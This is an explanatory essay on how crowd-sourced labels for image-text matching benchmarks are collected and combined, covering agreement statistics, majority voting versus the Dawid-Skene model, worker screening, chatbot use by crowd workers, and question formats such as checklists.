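Calculating kappa separately for each label can also help a team decide which labels to recheck. Bowman and colleagues did this for SNLI and got 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. When SNLI-VE replaced the captions with photos, about a third of the neutral labels became wrong, compared with less than 1% for the other two. Neutral's low kappa didn't predict the size of this problem and had a somewhat different cause, since the workers were disagreeing about captions. But a team with time to recheck only one label against the photos would have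 done well to choose neutral.

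## Turning several votes into one label

Most benchmarks turn each pair's votes into a single yes or no by majority. For *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) generated 27,500 images from 550 prompts and asked three people to call each image good or bad. An image was labeled good if at least two of the three said so. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts a careless worker's vote as much as a careful worker's.

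The simplest alternatives treat split pairs differently, and how much they help depends on why the workers disagreed. The table uses the two crowds from the previous section that are unanimous on 80% of pairs. The disagreements arise in one crowd because every worker makes occasional mistakes, and in the other because every worker guesses on 27% of pairs.

| What happens to split pairs | Pairs kept | Wrong labels if workers slip | Wrong labels if workers guess |
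|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 100% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Researchers drop them | 80% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| Two more workers vote | 100% | 0.3% | 13% |
| An expert who is never wrong decides | 100% | under 0.1% | 3% |

Collecting two more votes on each split pair fixes most slips, because several people seldom slip on the same pair. For SeeTRUE's split pairs, this would cost about $300. If the workers are guessing, the extra votes don't help. Even a perfect expert who reviews the split pairs would miss some errors, because three guessers agree by chance a quarter of the time and the expert never sees those pairs.

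Real crowds both slip and guess. For *KnowVis*, a benchmark of whether image generators get facts right, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five people each answer 288 yes/no questions about details of generated images. The five were unanimous on 83% of the questions and split three to two on 7%. With that much unanimity, slips alone would have split about 1% of the questions three to two, and guesses alone about 12%. Extra votes would therefore settle some of the split questions and leave many others as doubtful.

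### Dropping the split pairs

If researchers drop every split pair, the workers' votes agree on all the remaining pairs, and kappa rises to 1. This does not show how a new group of workers would vote on the same pairs. Three new workers would be unanimous on about 80% of the remaining pairs if slips caused the splits, no more than before, and on about 94% if guesses caused them.

Dropping pairs with split votes can also make a benchmark easier. Suppose an automatic judge gives the right answer on 95% of clear pairs and agrees with the label half the time on pairs where the workers guessed. The same judge scores 83% on the full set and 91% once the split pairs are removed.

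In *Equal But Not The Same*, Zhang, Hwa and Kovashka (2018) asked five Mechanical Turk workers per advertisement whether the image and the slogan each convey the same message without help from the other. The workers split three to two on nearly 40% of the ads. Zhang and colleagues suspected that an image and a slogan can carry the same message on one level but not on another. They wrote that they removed the ambiguous cases, and their final test set has 337 of the 1,000 ads they sampled.

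The filter was lopsided, though. An ad needed about four yes votes out of five to enter the set as a "yes", but any majority was enough for a "no". The averages and spreads that Zhang and colleagues report for each group fit only one distribution of five-vote results, in which 98 of the 169 "no" ads had split three to two. From the same distribution we can work out what removing those 98 ads as well would have done to the agreement figures:

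| | The 337 ads they used | Without three-to-two splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | 337 | 239 |
| Pairwise agreement | 66% | 76% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The votes on the other 239 ads are identical in both columns.

Ads with more agreement may also be easier for software to classify. In the study, a standard image-text matching model was right on 67% of the ads in the group with the most agreement, 60% in the next group and 57% in the group with the least. But the groups also differ in other ways, and several of the study's other classifiers don't follow this pattern.

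Researchers who filter can show the filter's effect by reporting agreement before and after. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) reports Krippendorff's alpha for each of its two prompt sets, first with all prompts and then with only those it classes as reliable. Alpha was higher after filtering on both sets.

### More votes, and agreement before discussion

Han, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EvalMuse-40K*, kept the pairs their annotators disagreed on and collected more scores for them. Three annotators rated each of 40,000 images from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its prompt. If the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, more annotators scored the pair, up to six in total. This happened for about a quarter of the pairs. The average score became the label.

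Han and colleagues say that adding three more annotators further reduced disagreement. That can't be right if they kept all the scores, because the highest and lowest of six scores are at least as far apart as the highest and lowest of the first three. Doubling the number of annotators does make the average more stable, cutting its standard error by about 30%. The procedure also doesn't recheck pairs that the first three annotators all misjudged in the same way.

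Other teams have annotators discuss their disagreements, or ask a senior person to rule on them, which researchers call adjudication. This can produce better labels, but agreement has to be calculated from the votes people cast beforehand, because kappa is supposed to measure how well one person's answer predicts another's when they work separately. If SeeTRUE's workers had discussed and settled half of their split pairs, unanimity would have risen from 80% to 90% and kappa from about 0.73 to 0.87. Settling all of them would have raised kappa to 1, but three new workers who had not joined the discussions would still have agreed at about 0.73.

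KnowVis had three people rate each image from 1 to 5 on image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, without seeing each other's scores. Their scores were identical in 57% of cases and one point apart in 30%. The other 13%, where scores were further apart, went to review. Yu and colleagues set the rules for review before the rating began, and calculated their alpha of 0.717 from the initial scores.

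The three raters still weren't completely independent, because the rating screen showed them an automatic judge's findings about the image. They may have agreed partly because they read the same findings.

### Weighting workers with the Dawid-Skene model

If some workers are much better than others, their votes should count for more, but it is hard to identify them without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the true answers.

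For yes/no votes on image-text pairs, their model estimates:

- the share of all pairs that match
- how often each worker says yes to a match, and how often to a mismatch
- the probability that each pair matches

Anyone who knew the true labels could count each worker's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could calculate the most likely labels. The method starts with rough labels and goes back and forth:

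1. Use the majority labels as a first guess.
2. Compare each worker's votes with the current labels to estimate that worker's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each pair matches.
4. Return to step 2, counting a pair with a 64% probability as 0.64 of a match and 0.36 of a mismatch. Stop when the numbers settle.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat vote on the same 1,000 pairs, half of which match. Ann and Bob are each right 70% of the time and Cat 95% of the time, on matches and mismatches alike, but the researchers don't know this. On average, all three will agree on 470 pairs. Ann will be outvoted on 210, Bob on 210 and Cat on 110.

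Measured against the majority labels, Ann and Bob each look 79% accurate and Cat looks 89% accurate. This understates the real gap between them, because Cat is marked wrong whenever she is right and Ann and Bob are both wrong.

For a pair that Ann and Bob accepted and Cat rejected, the chance of these votes is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.11 = 0.069 if the pair matches and 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.89 = 0.039 if it doesn't. The probability that Cat is right is 0.039 / (0.069 + 0.039), or 36%. The majority still wins at this point, but the pair no longer counts fully against Cat, and the estimates shift towards her in later rounds.

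| | Ann's and Bob's estimated accuracy | Cat's estimated accuracy | Chance that Cat is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 79% | 89% | 36% |
| Second round | 75% | 88% | 46% |
| Third round | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| When the numbers settle | 70% | 95% | 78% |

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes many more rounds to reach the last row. Majority voting gets 11% of these labels wrong, compared with 5% for the model, whose final labels always match Cat's.

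The model estimates separate error rates for matches and mismatches, so it can also correct for a worker who says yes too easily. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that also applies to images. Only 20% of items are a "yes", and two of three annotators vote yes on one item. Those two also vote yes on 40% and 30% of the items that should be a "no", while the third is more accurate, so the probability that the answer is yes is only 11%. A worker who clicks yes 90% of the time without looking has no effect on the estimates, because that vote is equally likely whether or not the pair matches.

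### What the model assumes

In the Dawid-Skene model, all matches are equally hard for a given worker, and so are all mismatches. Real pairs differ in difficulty, as the guessing crowd shows. Passonneau and Carpenter left difficulty out of their model to keep it simple, and note that including it would make the estimates less certain.

The model also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. If Ann and Bob both judge by resemblance and always vote the same way, the model fits best when it treats both as always right. Cat, who checks every detail, then looks like the bad worker, and the model picks Ann and Bob's answer whenever she disagrees with them. Majority voting would also get these pairs wrong, but it wouldn't give the wrong answer a probability near 100%.

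The two assumptions together can make the model far too confident when there are many votes. If 25 workers are each right 70% of the time and they split 16 to 9 on a pair, the model gives the majority answer a probability of 99.7%. This figure is correct if the nine made separate mistakes, but meaningless if they read the text differently.

The method also requires a record of who cast each vote, and it needs many votes from each person, because five labelled pairs are too few to estimate a worker's two error rates.

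### How it compared with majority voting

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the Dawid-Skene model on a task in which people choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Trained college students had already labelled about 1,000 sentences for each word. For 45 of these words, the researchers collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 Mechanical Turk workers and ran the model on these labels.

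The trained students agreed poorly, with an alpha below 0.5 for 20 of the 45 words. Even so, for 42 words the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 99%. The crowd labels cost 33 cents per sentence, compared with 70 cents for the students' labels, most of which came from one student each.

The model and the majority vote sometimes gave noticeably different results. For the verb "add", the model estimated that 51% of sentences used the most common meaning, well below the share from majority voting. This gap suggests that some workers chose that meaning too readily.

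These results are weaker evidence that the model is more accurate than majority voting. The students' labels matched the crowd's most popular answer consistently more often than the model's. Passonneau and Carpenter still prefer the model, partly because an earlier study had found it superior to majority voting, and the students' labels were not an answer key. But without one, their experiment can't show which method made fewer mistakes. The model's clear advantage is that it gives every label a probability, so users can give doubtful items less weight. With 25 votes per sentence, many of those 99% figures are probably too high for the reason given above.

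### Keeping the share of votes

Researchers can also use the share of yes votes as the label instead of choosing yes or no. Kim and colleagues used majority labels to test whether automatic scorers could separate good images from bad ones. With the same data, they used the average of the three votes to test whether the scorers ranked images in the same order as people.

With three votes, the share of workers who accept a pair can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it is a noisy estimate of the share in a large crowd. If half of all workers would accept a pair, three of them will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, so the pair will look clear-cut.

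In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had workers choose from more than a dozen possible relations between two terms in a medical sentence. The distribution of answers stopped changing at around 15 workers per sentence. A yes/no question may need fewer workers. At the rates Yarom and colleagues paid, 15 votes on each of SeeTRUE's 8,527 crowd-labelled pairs would have cost roughly $10,000 to $13,000, five times the cost of three votes.

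### Whether disagreement is a mistake

Aroyo and Welty think that removing disagreement is the wrong goal. They asked workers how antibiotics and typhus are related in two sentences. In the first, antibiotics are the standard treatment for typhus, and every worker picked "treats". In the second, people used DDT on the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War. Workers disagreed about this one because it only hints at the relation. Aroyo and Welty would keep both sentences but give the second less weight, so that software is penalized less for getting it wrong. They also argue that very detailed guidelines raise agreement without improving the labels, because they force people into choices they don't believe.

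Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a similar case for language data in general. People can disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers, and treating all disagreement as noise assumes that one true answer exists. Majority voting hides the evidence against that assumption, so Plank compiled a list of datasets that include the individual votes.

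A prompt that Yu and colleagues considered for KnowVis supports this view. It asked for clock faces for Tokyo and Los Angeles "in the morning". Suppose a generator draws both clocks at eight. A worker who thinks the prompt means morning in each city will click "Yes". Another who thinks it means one moment in time will click "No", because it is afternoon in Los Angeles when it is eight in the morning in Tokyo. Neither has made a mistake, and a majority label would only record which reading was more popular among three people. Yu and colleagues rejected the prompt during screening, before any workers voted on it.

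Many texts in a benchmark like SeeTRUE are literal, and those often have a right answer. For example, one photo shows a knife next to some carrots, and its altered caption calls the knife a spoon. If one worker in three accepts the caption, that worker is wrong on any reading of "spoon". A graded label of 1/3 would imply that the photo partly shows a spoon. Aroyo and Welty claim that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative, which is hard to believe for a question like this one. Their evidence comes from a much more open task, on which medical experts agreed for only 30% of the sentences.

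A researcher can't distinguish the clocks from the spoon by vote counts alone, since both could be two-to-one splits, but can often do so from the workers' reasons. SeeTRUE's workers had to describe the main error whenever they clicked "No", so every split pair should have at least one description. A researcher could read these descriptions, side with the dissenter who spotted a knife, and reword or flag the texts that people had understood in two ways.

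## Recruiting, screening and training the workers

No rule for combining votes can correct labels from workers who didn't look at the pictures, so researchers also try to control who votes. Most of them say little about how they do it. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generators and found that only 20 used human evaluation. Of those, 18 reported the number of rated images, four the number of ratings per image, and two the entry requirements for raters. None reported how well the raters agreed.

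### Answer labels and entry rules

Otani and colleagues then ran their own tests on Mechanical Turk, using 200 image-text pairs with captions from COCO. Half of the images were the original photographs, and Stable Diffusion generated the other half. Three workers rated each pair from 1 to 5 on how well the image matched the text and on how much it looked like a real photograph.

The first test compared two sets of answer labels for the same question about match. One set used vague labels such as "Matches just slightly", while the other used more precise labels based on counting errors, such as "Has a few minor discrepancies". Krippendorff's alpha for match was 0.07 with the vague labels and 0.26 with the precise ones.

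The second test kept the precise labels and varied who could take part. Every worker had to be an adult who accepted that some images might be offensive. Beyond that, there were four sets of rules:

| Extra entry rules | Alpha for match | Median seconds per task | Match score, generated images | Match score, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 completed tasks, at least 99% approved | 0.10 | 12 | 4.63 | 4.94 |
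| The same, plus location in an English-speaking country | 0.26 | 16 | 4.18 | 4.76 |
| The same, plus a three-question skills test | 0.40 | 20 | 4.23 | 4.67 |
| "Masters" only, a status Amazon gave to workers it rated highly | 0.44 | 25 | 4.18 | 4.81 |

The two tests show that raising agreement took both better labels and better workers. Alpha was only 0.07 when workers met the location rule but used the vague labels, and 0.10 when they used the precise labels but didn't have to meet the rule. It reached 0.26 only when Otani and colleagues combined the location rule with the precise labels.

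The experiment was small. Each worker could do at most 40 tasks, so as few as 15 people may have supplied the 600 ratings behind each row of the table. By a standard approximation, each alpha is uncertain by about ±0.09. The gap between the skills test (0.40) and Masters (0.44) could easily be due to chance, but both differ from approval history alone by too much for chance to explain.

An approval history is a weak filter because it records whether earlier clients accepted a worker's output, and many clients have no way of checking it. Otani and colleagues point out that workers can easily fake their location with software that hides where a computer is. The skills test raised agreement about match but left agreement about realism almost unchanged, at 0.37 compared with 0.39. It also shrank the pool of workers so much that the ratings took longer to collect. For these reasons Otani and colleagues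 used Masters in the rest of their work, although Amazon's criteria for the status were unclear. Only Mechanical Turk had this option, so researchers on other platforms can't use it. SeeTRUE's entry rules, which included a five-pair test, were closest to the third row.

### Weak screening also changes the scores

The workers with the weakest screening gave higher scores than the Masters did. Buying more votes from them would average out random noise but wouldn't remove this bias. They gave Stable Diffusion's images an average of 4.63 for match, compared with 4.18 from Masters. The gap was larger for realism, at 3.81 compared with 2.65, so the weakly screened workers leaned towards thinking that the generated images were real photographs, while the Masters leaned the other way.

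The higher scores make differences between images harder to detect. Real photographs scored 0.63 points higher than generated images for match when Masters did the rating, but only 0.31 points higher when approval history was the only filter. Collecting more votes from the same weakly screened pool would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error in it.

The scores also help explain the alpha of 0.10. The real photographs averaged 4.94 out of 5, so at least 94% of their ratings were fives. Ratings this lopsided lower alpha, just as a 90% share of yes answers lowers kappa, so agreement among hurried workers who click the top score every time does little to raise it.

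### The same workers on harder prompts

Otani and colleagues next had Masters rate images from four generators on three sets of prompts. Alpha for image-text match was 0.48 on COCO captions, 0.40 on PartiPrompts (another list of prompts for testing generators) and 0.19 on DrawBench. The entry rule was the same each time, so screening doesn't explain the differences.

Otani and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on DrawBench to its long texts, rare words and misspellings, which make the images hard to judge. SeeTRUE's workers also agreed least on DrawBench. Another likely reason is that the COCO set included real photographs, which scored far above most of the generated images. Workers agree more easily when some images are obviously better than others. The Masters also spent a median of only 14 seconds on each DrawBench image, compared with 18 on each COCO image, even though the DrawBench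 prompts were harder.

An alpha of 0.48 was enough for some clear findings. On COCO captions, human raters gave real photographs 4.78 for match, Stable Diffusion 4.35, and LAFITE, an older generator, 3.73. CLIPScore, the automatic scorer, ranked LAFITE first and the real photographs last. LAFITE probably came first because its training rewarded it for scoring well with CLIP, the model that CLIPScore uses.

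To see how many ratings an image needs, Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images, one real and one generated for each of 13 captions. When they drew only a few of the 60 at random, the generated images sometimes scored higher than the real ones on how well they matched the caption. They had picked captions on which workers disagreed in the pilot, so the result overstates the problem for ordinary captions. They also tested how many prompts are needed for a stable ranking of the four generators, but the paper gives the answer as more than 100 in one passage and more than 500 in another.

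### Training people instead of filtering them

In *EVALALIGN*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained their annotators because they needed detailed judgements of generated images to train an automatic judge. They wrote a guideline, explained it to the annotators and answered their questions. The annotators then did trial rounds on 50 images. After each round, Tan and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa and went through the guideline again. Kappa was 0.681 in the ninth round, and they then began the main annotation with ten annotators.

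Four experts checked random samples throughout the work. They sent back 423 answers for relabelling, and then 112 of them for a third attempt.

The kappa of 0.681 comes from the last trial round, not the finished dataset. It may also be slightly too high, because a team that repeats a trial until kappa looks good enough is more likely to stop after a lucky round. With only 50 images, chance can move kappa by 0.1 or more, though by less if each image came with several questions.

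Tan and colleagues' nine rounds of training produced a lower kappa than the 0.722 that SeeTRUE got from a crowd with a five-pair test. But they asked about fine details with several possible answers, while SeeTRUE asked one yes/no question, so the lower kappa doesn't mean the training failed. Their method also has an advantage that kappa doesn't measure. When annotators read a question in two ways, the trainers have to choose one reading and explain it, and they can publish that choice in the guideline, where anybody who disagrees with it can see it.

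### The trap in choosing workers who agree

Many teams pick workers by comparing their answers with the researchers' own. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Images Come From?*, a study of which countries the images in large training datasets come from. They had to check whether images whose captions mention a house, a flag or one of 18 other things actually show it. They recruited workers on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic researchers, tested them on a small set of images that the researchers had already labelled, and excluded anyone who agreed with the researchers on less than 70% of the set. Three of the remaining workers then voted on roughly 600 images for each of the 20 things, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.5 for apartments to 0.8 for cars, kitchens and a few others.

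Basu and colleagues describe the filter as a test of honesty, and it probably did remove people who clicked at random. But it can also remove honest people who understand the question differently. Suppose workers are asked whether an image shows an apartment, and 40% of the images show apartment buildings from the street. Half of the workers count these as apartments, and the other half count only interiors. All the workers agree about the remaining images, half of which show an apartment.

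Without a filter, two random workers agree on 80% of the images, and kappa is 0.6. If the researchers count only interiors, workers who count buildings agree with them on 60% of the images, so the filter removes those workers and kappa rises to 1. If the researchers count buildings instead, the filter removes the other half of the workers. Kappa is again 1, but 40% of the images get the opposite label.

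Kappa rose in this example because the researchers had selected workers who shared their reading of the question, not because anyone became more careful. It therefore measures agreement among like-minded workers rather than among people in general. That can be fine if the reading is the right one for the benchmark and the researchers state it, but it is misleading to present the kappa as evidence that the question was clear.

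Basu and colleagues at least screened people on different images from the ones they used to calculate kappa. The problem is worse if a team collects all the votes, drops the workers who disagree most, and recalculates kappa on what remains, which Otani and colleagues recommend as a way to improve quality. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried something similar with 276 Mechanical Turk workers who scored summaries of texts. They used a statistical method that, like the Dawid-Skene model, estimates each worker's competence from the votes alone. Alpha was 0.08 for all the workers together, 0.38 with a lenient cut-off for competence, and 0.75 with a strict one. But the strict cut-off kept fewer than 8% of the workers. It left 12 of the 30 tasks with no workers and the others with so few that the 0.75 was calculated from a small part of the data.

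Zhang and colleagues prefer to screen people in advance. They trained 200 workers, tested them against the researchers' own ratings and gave a long task to those who passed, to see who would finish it. Only 12 got through, at a cost of about $43 each. Eight of them completed the 30 tasks, with an alpha of 0.53.

That is a large improvement on 0.08, but it isn't clear that the answers were better. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' scores and the experts' scores was 0.03, but the sample was so small that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure produces agreement but doesn't guarantee correctness.

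Screening can inflate kappa by removing workers who reasonably disagree. A team can avoid most of this problem by screening only with pairs that have one defensible answer, such as a photo of a knife captioned "spoon". It can also report how many workers it removed, and kappa before and after their removal.

### Attention checks and pay

Attention checks are safer than agreement filters because the right answer doesn't depend on how a worker interprets the images. Zhang and colleagues put a highlighted instruction in their test that told workers to ignore the task and select particular answers. Of the 200 workers, 62 failed, and excluding them raised the average alpha in that test from 0.25 to 0.41. Such a check catches people who don't read the instructions, but a worker can pass it and still judge the images carelessly, for example by not counting the candles.

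A flat price per task can leave careful workers earning less per hour. Otani and colleagues paid four cents per task in their pilot. At the median speeds, workers with the weakest screening earned $12 an hour, while the Masters, who took twice as long, earned less than $6. Screening also takes workers' time. The first test in Zhang and colleagues' procedure paid $1 for about half an hour, and 174 of the 200 people who took it went no further.

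### How many workers use AI tools

Workers may now use language models to answer for them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. They cautioned that workers might use them less on other tasks.

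The newest measurements of AI use differ widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave the same five-minute survey about drones to about 50 people on each of two platforms, all in the US and with approval rates above 98%. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Neither figure is exact, since nobody knows who really used a chatbot, and a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate on Prolific of about 2% to 19%. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a larger study, found a similar rate on Prolific, about 9% of 928 participants between May and July 2025, despite measures to deter chatbot use.

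Xu and Malkin required workers to be in the US and have a good approval record, nearly the same rules as in the second row of Otani and colleagues' table. By 2025, these rules no longer kept workers on Mechanical Turk from using AI.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they thought came from a language model. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

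Measures to stop workers from using AI can have side effects. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), workers asked not to use language models wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords.

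These figures all come from written answers. Clicking "Yes" on an image-text pair takes a second or two, and pasting the image into a chatbot takes longer, so a worker has much less reason to use one. The risk is greater when the task also asks for an explanation, as SeeTRUE's did after every "No", or when a browser agent can do the whole task unattended. Xu and Malkin found no participants using such agents, but they collected their data before the agents were widely available. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered experiment with a planned 3,000 participants, includes data labelling among its tasks and should provide more direct evidence of how often workers use AI for it.

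### Why copying a model can raise kappa

Workers who use chatbots can raise or lower agreement. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots all passed the check, so Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Random clicking would lower kappa in an image-labelling study.

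Copying a model's answers does the reverse, because workers who ask the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose half the pairs are matches, and workers who judge for themselves are right on 92.8% of pairs, like the crowd in the earlier example that makes occasional slips. Some of their votes instead come from a model that is right on 85% of pairs.

| Share of votes copied from the model | Fleiss' kappa | Wrong majority labels |
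|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 1.5% |
| Half | 0.73 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 14% |
| All | 1.00 | 15% |

When workers copy half of their votes from a model, kappa stays the same but almost six times as many labels are wrong. When they copy every vote, agreement is perfect and the majority label is just the model's answer. The model's mistakes become shared errors, like those workers make when they all overlook the same detail.

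Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that people readily adopt a model's answers. They had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt, and showed some of them labels suggested by GPT-4. All five people chose only 8% of the labels GPT-4 would have proposed when they saw no suggestions, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. They warn that showing several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises measures of agreement.

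The suggestions also distorted the evaluation of GPT-4. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without them and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen them. A benchmark for automatic judges would have the same problem if its workers had copied from one of the judges or from a closely related model.

If the model in the example were right on 99% of pairs, workers who copied its answers would produce better labels than workers who judged the pairs themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' test on 50 questions, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', compared with 0.03 for the crowd's. But a team can't tell from kappa whether copying has made its labels better or worse, and copied labels are not independent human evidence about what models get wrong.

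Teams that want help from a model can keep the votes independent by showing annotators its answer only after they have made their own first judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts by the characteristics of their speakers, did this, and the model's output revealed some labels that people had overlooked. For image-text pairs, a team could calculate kappa from the first votes, then look for missed details where the model's answer differs.

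A team can also test whether workers are secretly copying answers from AI models. It could run a few popular models on its image-text pairs, find some that they get wrong, and check whether workers make the same mistakes unusually often.

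## Question format: one yes/no, a scale, a checklist or word-by-word marks

SeeTRUE's workers gave a single yes or no about the whole text. Researchers can also ask for a rating, ask about each detail separately, have workers mark the wrong words, or show two images and ask which one fits the text better. The same people can agree well in one format and poorly in another, and the format can also change how they rank generators.

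### Five ways to ask about one image

Suppose the prompt is "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant" and the generator draws the zebra on the left.

| Format | What a worker does | Score for this image |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no | Answers "No" when asked if every detail is correct | 0 |
| Five-point scale | Rates how well the image fits the text, perhaps 3 out of 5 | 0.6 |
| Checklist | Answers "Yes" to "Is there a zebra?" and "Is there a fire hydrant?", and "No" to "Is the zebra to the right of the fire hydrant?" | 0.67 |
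| Word marks | Clicks "right" as wrong and leaves the other eight words alone | 0.89 |
| Choice between two images | Picks the image that fits the text better, or "Unsure" | none on its own |

This image is a mismatch by SeeTRUE's definition, and only the yes/no question gives that result directly. The scale, the checklist and the word marks give partial credit, and how much depends on how the researchers count. A worker who clicks all four words of "to the right of" has spotted the same mistake as one who clicks only "right", but the extra clicks lower the image's score to 0.56. If the prompt had also asked for a sunny day and the image showed one, the checklist score would rise to 0.75, even though the zebra would still be in the wrong place.

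*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* used all the formats except the single yes/no. For the scale, workers answered "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (consistent). The numbers in between had no description, so each worker had to decide what a 3 meant. Otani and colleagues' results suggest that vague labels like these lower agreement. Judging by the published examples, the score is the rating divided by five, so an image that everybody rates 1 still gets 0.2.

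Workers who choose between two images don't have to decide what a 3 on a rating scale means. Three workers vote on each pair, the majority wins, and a tie counts as "Unsure". But the winning image may still match the prompt poorly. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from six per prompt for four generators to 45 for ten.

### Building a checklist from the text

TIFA, a method from 2023, made checklists popular for testing image generators. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions with expected answers, and a second model answers them by looking at the image. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. People can answer the same questions in place of the second model.

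In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found several faults in the questions that such methods produced. A "No" to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the color is wrong or that there is no motorcycle. Asking both "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" counts the same detail twice. A model would also sometimes answer that there was no motorcycle, then that the motorcycle was blue.

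Their own method has three steps. A language model breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that an image can make true or false, turns each statement into a yes/no question, and records which questions depend on others. For the prompt "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors", the checklist might be:

1. Is there a motorcycle?
2. Is the motorcycle blue? (depends on 1)
3. Are there doors?
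4. Is the paint on the doors chipped? (depends on 3)
5. Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? (depends on 1 and 3)

Workers who answer "No" to a question skip the questions that depend on it, and the researchers have to decide how to score the skipped ones. An image with chipped doors and no motorcycle gets 2 out of 5 if skipped questions count as failures, and 2 out of 3 if they are left out of the average. Counting them as failures also multiplies disagreement. If one worker thinks the vehicle is a scooter and answers "No" to question 1, that single doubt makes the worker differ from the others on three questions.

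Three experts checked the questions for 30 prompts. They found that 96.5% of Cho and colleagues' questions covered a single thing, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. About a third of TIFA's questions were duplicates, compared with 2.5% of Cho and colleagues'. Cho and colleagues' questions also covered every detail that people had listed for these prompts.

A badly written question produces a bad label no matter how many workers answer it. One Gecko prompt specified a scene without cars, but the language model wrote a checklist question about whether there were cars. Workers who marked individual words found nothing wrong with any of the four generated images, while the checklist scored the same images between 0.5 and 0.67.

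Splitting a text into details also doesn't make vague details clearer. Cho and colleagues' workers disagreed about whether an object was "roundish" and whether a painting was "highly detailed". Someone giving one answer for the whole text can ignore "highly detailed", but someone filling in a checklist has to decide on it. Questions about plain lettering can go wrong too. Workers answered "No" when asked whether a sign said "no dogs", and Cho and colleagues think they took the question to mean that the sign should say only that.

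### Why one yes/no loses agreement on a long text

Suppose an image shows every detail of a text correctly, and a worker recognizes each true detail 97% of the time. If the worker accepts a text only when every detail seems right, they will accept a text with five details 86% of the time and one with ten details 74% of the time.

Real workers can be about this accurate. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested generators that combine several reference pictures according to a written instruction in *MDMR-Bench*. Five annotators answered yes/no checklist questions about 800 images, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 over 5,924 decisions. If about two thirds of the answers were yes, as the generators' scores suggest, pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 95% of the time, which is roughly what you would expect if each annotator were right 97% of the time.

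The table shows what happens to matching images as the text gets longer. For the kappa column, half the images match and the other half have one wrong detail, which each worker notices 97% of the time.

| Details in the text | Two workers agree on a matching image | Fleiss' kappa for one yes/no | Matching images that a majority of three rejects | The same, if workers vote on each detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
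| 1 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 76% | 0.70 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.54 | 17% | 2.6% |

The kappa for five details is close to SeeTRUE's 0.722, so missing the odd detail could explain most of the disagreement there.

Workers who answer a checklist agree on 94% of the questions whatever the length of the text, but their kappa also falls as texts get longer. When texts have ten details, the right answer is "Yes" for 95% of the questions. Because the votes are so lopsided, kappa for the individual questions is only 0.59, barely above the 0.54 for a single yes/no question.

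The main benefit of voting on each detail is more accurate final labels. If one of three workers makes a mistake about the zebra and another makes a mistake about the hydrant, the other two workers outvote each mistake. The same two mistakes would produce a wrong majority if the workers voted on the whole text. Adding more votes on the whole text is a poor substitute, since even seven workers would reject 8% of the matching images with ten details.

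This calculation assumes that workers check every detail and miss them independently. Workers who go by overall resemblance would accept a long text more often.

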